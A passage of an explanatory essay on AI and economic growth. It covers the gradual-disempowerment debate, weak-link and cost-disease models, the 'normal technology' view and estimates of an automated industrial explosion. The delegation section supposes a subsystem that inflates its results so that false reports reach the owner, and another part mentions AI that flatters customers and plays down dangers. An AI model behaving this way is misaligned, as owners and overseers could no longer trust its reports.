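The share of output needed to support people also depends on how large the economy is when they need support. In a later debate, one participant estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 percent of world output, and another replied that maintaining today's living standards would take nearly all of it. If the economy grew a thousandfold, today's entire output would be only 0.1 percent of the total, so maintaining those standards for everyone would be easy if food and land did not become too expensive. If the economy had only tripled,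 it would still take a third of output.

Critch worried about these early years. He accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but thought that firms that ignored human values could gain an important lead before then. Christiano kept asking where the lead would come from, if not from using misaligned AI. Critch's best answer was that groups with simple, shared aims cooperate more easily. Christiano replied that the firms in the story compete for profit, so they would have no more reason than anyone else to share what they knew.

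Shulman, who joined the discussion, doubted that governments would let a few company boards destroy the world. In 2021, he put US output at over $20 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, and pointed out that powerful states regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He thought leaders would hear about a coming disaster in time if their AI advisers did not lie about it, and that there would be few enough leaders to strike a bargain. But he thought governments might fail to prevent the disaster if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

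Critch was less confident, seeing at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Shulman also thought it possible, but unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, Shulman said such advisers could, for example, tell a government during a pandemic which official to replace or which regulation to cancel to get a vaccine sooner. He was wary of pausing AI development too early, arguing that a later pause would achieve more and that an early voluntary one might use up people's willingness to pause again. His case is strongest where leaders want to hear the truth. In the later debate over gradual disempowerment, one participant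 asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

That debate began after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in 2025. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied the same year in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agreed that people would stop earning wages, but objected that they would still own capital and that AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could take more than half of the wages in tax.

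Davidson thought most people were at risk, because only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital and states that no longer need their citizens' work may neglect them. But he saw no good reason why the few people who run leading states and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned. They could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and they would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson guessed that a scenario in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

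Kulveit answered that investing across the whole economy is difficult while technology is transforming it. He also argued that people who live on capital depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today. One of Kulveit's colleagues replied that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, whereas a worker can still earn a living if she loses her savings. The colleague added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant replied that most AI systems would probably face the same barriers, so the barriers would favour wealthy investors over other people but would not give AI systems an advantage.

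Kulveit also doubted that formal authority would continue to give people real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the money is spent. AI systems that worked for a government department might likewise serve the department, while the humans at the top only approved their decisions. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. These cases suggest that rulers notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it, although they may fail.

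David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, responded to an objection from Ryan Greenblatt and others that if everybody had an AI system aligned with them, these systems would work on the problem of gradual disempowerment for the people they represented. Duvenaud called the objection obvious and said the paper had not directly addressed it. He answered that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. In an arms race between several small states, for example, AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might make threats and binding commitments that prevented one. He was unsure which was more likely, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

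He compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans loyally represent the monkeys, but others care only about growth, can spend all their time on it, and bid more and more for the land. Eventually even monkeys who own shares have to sell the forest, and then they run out of money paying rent. The example shows how people with loyal agents could still lose their homes, but it assumes that the monkeys' investments grow more slowly than the price of land. If Shulman is right, patient monkeys could avoid that.

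In another exchange, a defender of the thesis imagined two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but insists that its humans stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives, so the defender expected team A to win and its humans to lose control.

A critic replied that team B's AI could seek power in the same way and let the humans decide later how to use it. If alignment is solved, this puts team B at almost no disadvantage, and it wins nearly half the time. If alignment is not solved, team B has to stop and work on it. If team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it spends a month on alignment, it stays ahead in a third of cases. If that month's work succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with humans in charge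 falls to one in six. The critic assumed a single delay, whereas the defender expected safety to remain a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasted.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also argued that after early success, people would still have to find a stable way to keep control while AI systems outdid them by a growing margin in almost everything. The replies make it seem less likely that every human would lose power if AI systems were well aligned, but they give much less reason to think that people who are neither rich nor powerful would keep what influence they have.

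### Long chains of delegation and secure property

The owner of the motor group can direct it without understanding it only if the AI systems stay aligned as they hand work to other systems and the law continues to protect her property.

Suppose first that her property is safe but alignment fails somewhere along the chain. The system that talks to her may be honest but rely on a planning system, which relies on thousands of others that choose suppliers, design robots and train their own replacements. If one of these learned to make its results look better than they were, the honest system at the top could pass on false reports. She would still own every share, but she could no longer rely on the group to carry out her orders.

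Davidson sees some hope that AI systems that are aligned well enough could help align the next ones better, with errors shrinking each generation. He also describes how this could fail in a world with about 20 leading AI companies. Many customers might prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. A minority would still pay for truthful systems, but they would use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy would shrink. Engineers might then know how to build a trustworthy AI manager but find too few buyers for it.

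Even if every system is aligned, she could lose control if her property is not secure. A government could nationalise the group or tax away its profits, and a perfectly obedient manager would start taking instructions from somebody else, though the machines might run just as well as before. The public could gain from this if the government answered to its citizens. If it did not, alignment would make the new owner's power harder to resist, because there would be no human managers to refuse an order.

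With both in place, the owner could direct a group that she did not understand. The schoolteacher with a pension would have much less say, and somebody with no shares would have none as an owner. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* agreed with Greenblatt that the process was a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed nearly everyone who did not share his ideology, as long as the AI systems still obeyed him.

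## The view that people remain the bottleneck and stay in charge

The owner of the motor group has to rely on loyal AI systems only if the group can run without people. Many economists doubt that firms will reach that point soon, because they expect some tasks to stay hard to automate for decades. They argue that output can then grow only as fast as people can do those tasks. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a different argument, that people will go on deciding what AI systems should do and checking the results, partly because people will insist on it.

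### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Suppose a worker can either make ten motors a day or look after five patients in a nursing home. New machinery then lets the worker make a hundred motors a day. The motor factory can now pay much more, so the nursing home has to raise wages to keep its staff, although each worker there still looks after five patients. A day's care for one patient used to cost as much as two motors and now costs as much as twenty.

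Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people want care as much as before, it takes a growing share of their spending, and improvements in motors matter less and less to the economy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the idea to automation and suggests that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

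### The weak-link model

A weak link is a task that nothing can speed up or replace, so it limits everything that depends on it. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, and making a motor takes 20 tasks with five workers on each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks and do them almost instantly. At first output does not rise, because the same five people still do the last task at the old pace. If the other 95 learn that task and join them, the factory can make 20 times as many motors, but adding more machines will not raise output any further.

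The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy if no task can substitute for another and the number of workers stays the same. If people must still do 5 percent of the work they do now, or two hours of a forty-hour week, output can rise at most 20-fold. For output to rise a thousandfold, that share must fall to 0.1 percent, or about two and a half minutes a week.

The strict cap depends heavily on what the 5 percent is a share of. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines already did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. If people ended up with 5 percent of all tasks, their share would fall only from 19 percent to 5, and the cap would be less than fourfold.

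Real economies have some room to substitute. The motor group could save on human inspectors by building three motors for every two it needs and scrapping any that its sensors doubt. Aghion and colleagues allow for this in their production function, a formula that gives output from the machines and workers available:

Y = A × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, K is the quantity of machines and other capital, and L is the number of workers. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and people do the remaining 1 − β. The model spreads machines and workers evenly, so each automated task gets K/β machines and each human task gets L/(1 − β) workers. The negative number ρ measures how poorly tasks substitute for one another.

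Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 3 percent. When σ is close to zero, the formula behaves like the factory with 20 tasks.

A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Therefore, as machines become unlimited, the machine term in the brackets vanishes, and output depends only on the human tasks. If people do every task at the start, output can rise by a factor of at most (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)). The table applies this formula to several values of σ.

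| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest rise in output if people must do 5% of the work | Human share that permits a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20-fold | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 72-fold | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 400-fold | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 160,000-fold | 18% |

If σ is 1 or above, there is no cap, so the argument depends on a number that economists cannot observe directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but σ in the model should be lower than those estimates, because they also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. A low σ would produce that result, since extra computing is worth little when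 other tasks hold production back. However, these estimates come from an economy in which people still do many tasks, and a firm with almost unlimited robots might find substitutes that nobody has had reason to look for.

The caps also assume that all workers freed by automation move to the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the number of workers on each remaining task unchanged, so for the same 5 percent it gives only a 3.6-fold rise at σ = 0.3. Moving the freed workers to those tasks multiplies output by another 20, which gives the 72-fold rise in the table.

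Their most striking example rests on a similar assumption. They suppose that AI systems do all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the American economy, with unlimited productivity. At σ = 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. But in this example the office workers produce nothing after AI replaces them. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, did them equally well and so doubled the labour there, output would rise by nearly a half.

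### How fast the weak links might go

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, and research makes more automation possible. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950. Annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without any acceleration. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Annual growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

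The slow version rests on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points. They label the draft preliminary. Both versions also extend past rates of automation into the future, so neither describes what would happen if AI systems learned to do most jobs within a few years.

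Whatever the speed, the model is encouraging for workers. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so that the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that most spending goes to the few things people still do. Wages collapse in Kulveit and colleagues' model, which differs mainly in that the human share reaches zero. As long as some essential work needed people, households would keep the spending power that makes firms serve them, and strikes would still be damaging.

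### Binder's reply

Binder accepts that cost disease is real and that people may want humans to keep babysitting and singing. He denies that this limits physical output, since smelting copper doesn't require babysitters. The model of Aghion and colleagues describes GDP, which could reach a cap while the number of motors rose a thousandfold. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a bad night, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Of these, only the rewiring and the negotiation would delay the motor group.

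Binder then considers what happens if production itself still needs people for one task in 20. He argues that workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. By then, he thinks, somebody will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks. His 20-fold figure is the same as the strict cap, so he and the economists agree on the arithmetic, but they disagree about how long the last 5 percent of tasks would still need people.

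His reply assumes people can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them. A purchasing manager may not become a competent electrician, and the work may be a thousand miles from her home. It also assumes that the one task in 20 takes about a twentieth of people's working time. If it takes a fifth, the cap is fivefold. And it assumes that more people get the task done faster, which is true of wiring buildings but not of running a ten-year clinical trial.

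The assumption about timing is harder to defend. If output doubled every year, as Binder's growth model implies for a fully automated economy, it would reach 20 times its starting level in a little over four years. If it doubled every two years, it would take almost nine. Binder expects a slower start, which would allow some extra time. Even so, otherwise capable machines would have to master the tasks they still couldn't do within about a decade.

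In the worked example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, machines master physical work about 80 years after they master cognitive work. Binder expects no such gap, because he thinks an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This part of his reply relies on new technology arriving in time, although his growth calculation assumes none.

If he is wrong about the last tasks, growth would stall at 20-fold, far short of a thousandfold but still a huge change. Binder estimates that physical output would have to grow more than tenfold before everyone in the world could live as a wealthy American does now, not counting goods and services that would become affordable only with cheap production.

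### Slow adoption and human supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it. This is what they mean by "normal". The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

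Narayanan updated the argument in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He described four stages: researchers improve AI models, companies turn them into products, early users try the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. He expects the fourth stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun. When factories first adopted electricity, their owners replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept everything else, which gained them little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to rearrange buildings, training and labour law accordingly.

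Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI systems. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same answer twice, coping with small changes and detecting wrong answers. An AI system that completes 70 percent of tasks is useful if a manager knows which 70 percent, but if it might fail at any of them, somebody has to check all its work.

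Jobs would move towards telling AI systems what to do and checking what they have done. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does all the lifting. He goes further in an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), where he predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. People would keep the tasks that nobody can specify, such as working out what to do next, because they would be wary of dangers they had not foreseen.

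Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. But he doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Software engineers in 2026

Programming is a good early test of this view, because AI systems are especially capable at it and few laws restrict its automation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI systems have taken over much of the building. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent.

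The weak-link model predicts something close to this. Narayanan estimates that coding is about a third of engineers' work. If machines did that third instantly and engineers spent the time saved on the other two thirds, output would rise by at most 50 percent. But poor code may explain part of the shortfall. In another study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, developers saved only 44 percent of the code that agents produced.

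Several companies blamed AI for large job cuts in 2026. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and Snap cut about 1,000 in April. Narayanan and Kapoor found that both were under financial pressure. They also found that when New York State asked companies whether automation was behind their mass layoffs, only one had said yes by late May, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

Those filings would miss the most likely effect of AI, slower hiring, because companies do not have to report people they never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies mostly respond to AI this way. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. So AI has already reduced demand for human programmers to some extent, without replacing them.

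Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. This counts against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment by 2026. It is much weaker evidence about automated firms, because current AI systems still need supervision and everyone in the debate agrees that such systems leave work for people. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make it a normal technology.

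### Limits on growth and choices about control

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that even if the technical limits on AI systems disappear, people can choose to keep humans accountable through law, policy and shared norms. Unlike the weak links in the economists' argument, which limit growth whether or not anybody wants them to, this accountability depends on people deciding to keep it and sticking to that decision despite possible drawbacks.

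The need for human labour could limit output even as people lost control of it. Suppose the motor group still needed electricians to wire its new plants, but AI systems decided where to build them and what to make there. The electricians would limit how fast the group grew. They could also strike, which would give them leverage if they organised and the group could not wait for them. But they would not choose the group's products, and its owner might not either.

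A bottleneck does not prevent damage either. *AI Links, 8/21/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jones warns that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits. Someone who used AI to break into the financial system could cause great harm by damaging only one essential link.

People could also stay in charge of an economy with no bottleneck. A board that decides once a year whether the group may open new mines does not need a thousand times as many members when the group makes a thousand times as many motors. If the AI systems carry out the board's decisions faithfully, output can grow without limit while human work on those decisions stays constant.

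Supervising AI systems in detail, by contrast, takes more work as output grows. Narayanan and Kapoor say that engineers need a deep understanding of a system to answer for it, and they report that supervising AI agents is surprisingly tiring. One prominent developer said it left him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. If the motor group's 400 employees had to check every design and contract, output could not rise a thousandfold unless each of them checked a thousand times as much. The group would have to grow more slowly or leave most decisions unchecked.

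Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move up to broader decisions as AI systems take over narrower ones. They argue that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any company an advantage, so people turn to decisions that still do. An online post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions how far this can go. It interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions made by someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. People turned to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscle power, and the post asks what they would turn to next.

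## Could physical output grow a thousandfold?

The caps in the weak-link model apply only while some work still needs people. If machines could do all of it, production could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). That would take 10 years if output doubled every year, about 17 years if it doubled every 20 months, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. An economy growing by 3 percent a year would need about 234 years.

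These figures assume steady doubling. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of technical papers behind Binder's article, acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that these economists are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Even if it did, it would still be uncertain whether an automated economy could double in a year or two, and whether it could do so ten times in a row.

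### How fast machines could copy themselves

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began to record what each industry needs from all the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, together with tables of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. (The technical papers work with 398, because the rest have no matching entry for both the industry and its product.)

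Binder combines these tables with a model from the late 1930s by the mathematician John von Neumann, which *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) calls a cornerstone of growth theory. The model describes an economy that puts everything it makes back into production. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow without running short of any good. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* defines this rate using the largest number ρ for which the economy can make at least ρ times as much of every good as it uses as input.

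A tiny version of the motor group might own 100 identical machines and make only steel and more machines. Each machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the workshop builds two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each. With 50 machines in each place, the steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the workshop to build 100 machines. The group then has 200 machines, and if it keeps splitting them evenly, the number doubles every year. If it had put 80 machines in one place and 20 in the other, it could have built only 40 new ones before running out of either steel or workshop time.

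Now suppose every machine needs an operator and only 100 people can do the job. New machines would stand idle, so the group would have no reason to build them and would sell its output instead. Binder thinks this is why Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If a robot could operate a machine and cost a tenth as much to build as the machine, the shortage of operators would end. The group could add about 91 machines with robots in the first year, so growth would slow from 100 percent to 91 percent.

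The full calculation does the same for about 400 industries at once. In simplified notation, it solves

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

where x lists the output of every industry, A·x is the goods that production uses up, and D·x is the replacement of worn-out equipment. K·x is the equipment and buildings needed to produce x, so an economy growing at rate g has to add g·K·x of them each year. Binder looks for the largest g that satisfies the equation, and only one mix of industries can sustain it. The doubling time is then about 0.69 divided by g.

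The table gives doubling times calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds a complication to the one above it. "Round the clock" means wartime shifts, with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, round the clock | Thousandfold rise, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 8 years |
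| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 10 years |
| Buildings and equipment arrive late | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 22 years |

Delays slow growth because equipment produces nothing until it is installed. If its new machines took an extra year to install, the tiny group would grow by about 62 percent a year instead of doubling. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

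Consumption slows growth more than delays do. If the tiny group sold half the machines it built, it would add 50 to its first 100 in a year and take nearly 21 months to double. Binder's article gives 20 months, or about 1.7 years, for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is between the 2.2 years in the table's last row and the 1.2 years he calculates for plants that never stop.

Cheap robots are not enough to make the whole economy double quickly. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. But a new robot needs a machine to operate, metal to work on and electricity, so the economy also has to build mines and power stations. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third.

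The article also says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. But in the technical papers, such a rise cuts growth by about two fifths, and the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts goes from 0.9 years to 1.5. Computing costs are especially uncertain because they depend on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, which spans four orders of magnitude. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chips, which come from a very complex industry with long lead times, might limit growth in everything else, if not at the first doubling then at the fourth. Binder was sceptical but said he had not looked into it in detail, and that a large category in his data might hide the problem.

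Binder found similar rates when he repeated the calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries, leaving out Ireland and Britain because of problems with their figures. He also argues that his main estimate is cautious, because people designed today's factories around expensive workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he strips out the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that only human workers need, and allows cheaper machines that wear out sooner, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's, because it used more workers and less machinery to make the same goods.

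### The slow first years

No country could start at these speeds, because none has the right mix of industries. Machinery is 1.1 percent of American output, but it would be about 17 percent of the fastest-growing economy. Suppose the tiny group begins with 80 machines in the steelworks and 20 in the workshop, and cannot move them. It builds only 40 in the first year. If it puts all 40 in the workshop, it can build 120 in the second year and place them so that the steelworks and the workshop have 130 each. It can then double its machines every year.

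The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works through this transition for 71 industries without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment to expand. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so if the remaining eight took 20 months each, it would take about 20 years from the day machines could do everything.

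A small group of investors could also start the process alone. Binder imagines an automated sector that receives a fixed share of national output each year and reinvests everything it makes. If it receives 13 percent, roughly the share the United States spends on equipment, buildings and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If it receives a tenth of one percent, doubling takes only about twelve years.

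All of this is calculation, and it holds if the assumptions are right. The main assumption is that machines can do every job in every industry the growing economy needs, including repairs, negotiations and dealing with accidents. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth steelworks would run as well as the first, that regulators would not hold up construction, and that owners would choose to reinvest. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made the similar criticism that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but barely address how likely it is.

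### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar doubling times a year earlier by much simpler methods. They warn that *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is a rough note. Their scenario begins before robots are good enough to replace manual workers. AI systems monitor workers through cameras and microphones and tell each person what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this makes workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers who move to manual jobs double the manual workforce. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains give a tenfold rise in physical output. Reaching a thousandfold rise would take a further hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings.

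The tenfold figure looks too high. The threefold gain comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and some of that gap must reflect better workers, who are already included in the twofold gain. Binder cites American data in which a plant near the top of its industry produces only about 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average plant. He also attributes only about a third of the wider gap between strong and weak plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Better instructions also do not create copper or electricity. In Binder's model, doubling the electricity supply takes about four years even with free labour.

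In the next stage, robots build robots, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value American manufacturing produced in 2022 with the value of its physical capital. Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, they give these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an economy that produces well over $20 trillion a year, and Binder, using the same agency's data, puts all private equipment and structures outside housing at about $27 trillion.

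The mistake does not affect the ratio, which suggests that factories could replace themselves in about two years. If new equipment started work at once, compounding would shorten that to 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wore out every year, it would take 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for better management by AI systems and estimate a year or less. But much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that cannot be used to build a factory, and factories depend on mines, roads and power stations that the $5.4 trillion excludes. Binder's tables deal with both problems, so his estimate deserves more weight.

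The second method is to estimate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because builders would need new factories and would pay heavily to put them up in weeks. They then shorten it, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price, and again reach about a year. They give this method less weight than the first. Their note is also inconsistent, giving about a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix.

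They expect growth to speed up later as robots become cheaper to make. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which they take as evidence that complex machines might eventually multiply that fast too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same comparison but points out that, unlike fruit flies, robot production could be slowed by the need for planning approval. Fruit flies also find their food ready-made, whereas a growing robot population would have to smelt the metal for new robots.

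### Robot production today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimate how many robots of each kind the world makes.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
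| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The number of humanoid robots is already doubling faster than Binder's economy, but from a very small base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms do most of the industrial work, and their numbers grow slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the world's stock of industrial robots rose by 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 80 years. The federation does not expect a surge. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that the federation forecasts 655,000 new robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so the number added each year would grow by about 7 percent annually.

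Demand could quickly change this if robots became able to do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière used earlier emergencies as a guide. American production of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government spending.

Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, are the parts most likely to run short. Current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other product used them, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030,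 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in total about four years after full automation, which is at the optimistic end of this range. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers are still in charge, and they leave out robots that build robots, which matter most for a thousandfold rise.

### Dark factories and what still needs people

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run without people on the floor, so it needs no lighting. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots in this way since 2001, and the line can run unattended for up to 30 days. A Philips plant in the Netherlands used 128 robots to make electric shavers, with nine people checking quality at the end. These lines repeat a narrow set of movements on parts that arrive in known positions. People still design the products, set up the lines for new models, repair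 breakdowns and build the factories.

Robots also do a fairly small range of jobs elsewhere. About 59 percent of new industrial robots move objects or load and unload other machines, according to Yeni Şafak, and another 16 percent weld or solder. The world has 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, by the International Federation of Robotics' count. Agility, an American company, plans to employ 500 people at a factory that it hopes will produce 10,000 humanoid robots a year.

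Robots already help to make robots, but no group of factories copies itself. For Binder's growth rate to apply, machines would have to do every step, from mining the raw materials to finishing the robot. A dark factory automates only a small part of that process, and it doesn't show that automating the rest is impossible or that it will happen soon.

Earlier attempts to automate whole plants also show why the first years might go slower than in the model. General Motors opened its Hamtramck plant in Detroit in 1985 with about 260 robots. Some sprayed paint on one another instead of on the cars, and the company had to send cars to an older plant for repainting. The robots followed fixed programs and could not see what they were doing. A system that detected its mistakes would avoid this failure, but getting a plant full of new machines to work together might still take years.

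More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. The economist Kristina McElheran and her co-authors used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study American manufacturers that adopted AI in production. Productivity and profits fell at first, especially at older firms, and about a third of the older plants' losses came from abandoning established management practices. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster over time. Binder replies to such evidence that slow adoption delays an industrial explosion without preventing it. This is plausible if the delay is a few years, but less so if firms have to work through similar problems each time the machines change, which would happen often in a fast-growing economy.

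### Energy, land and heat

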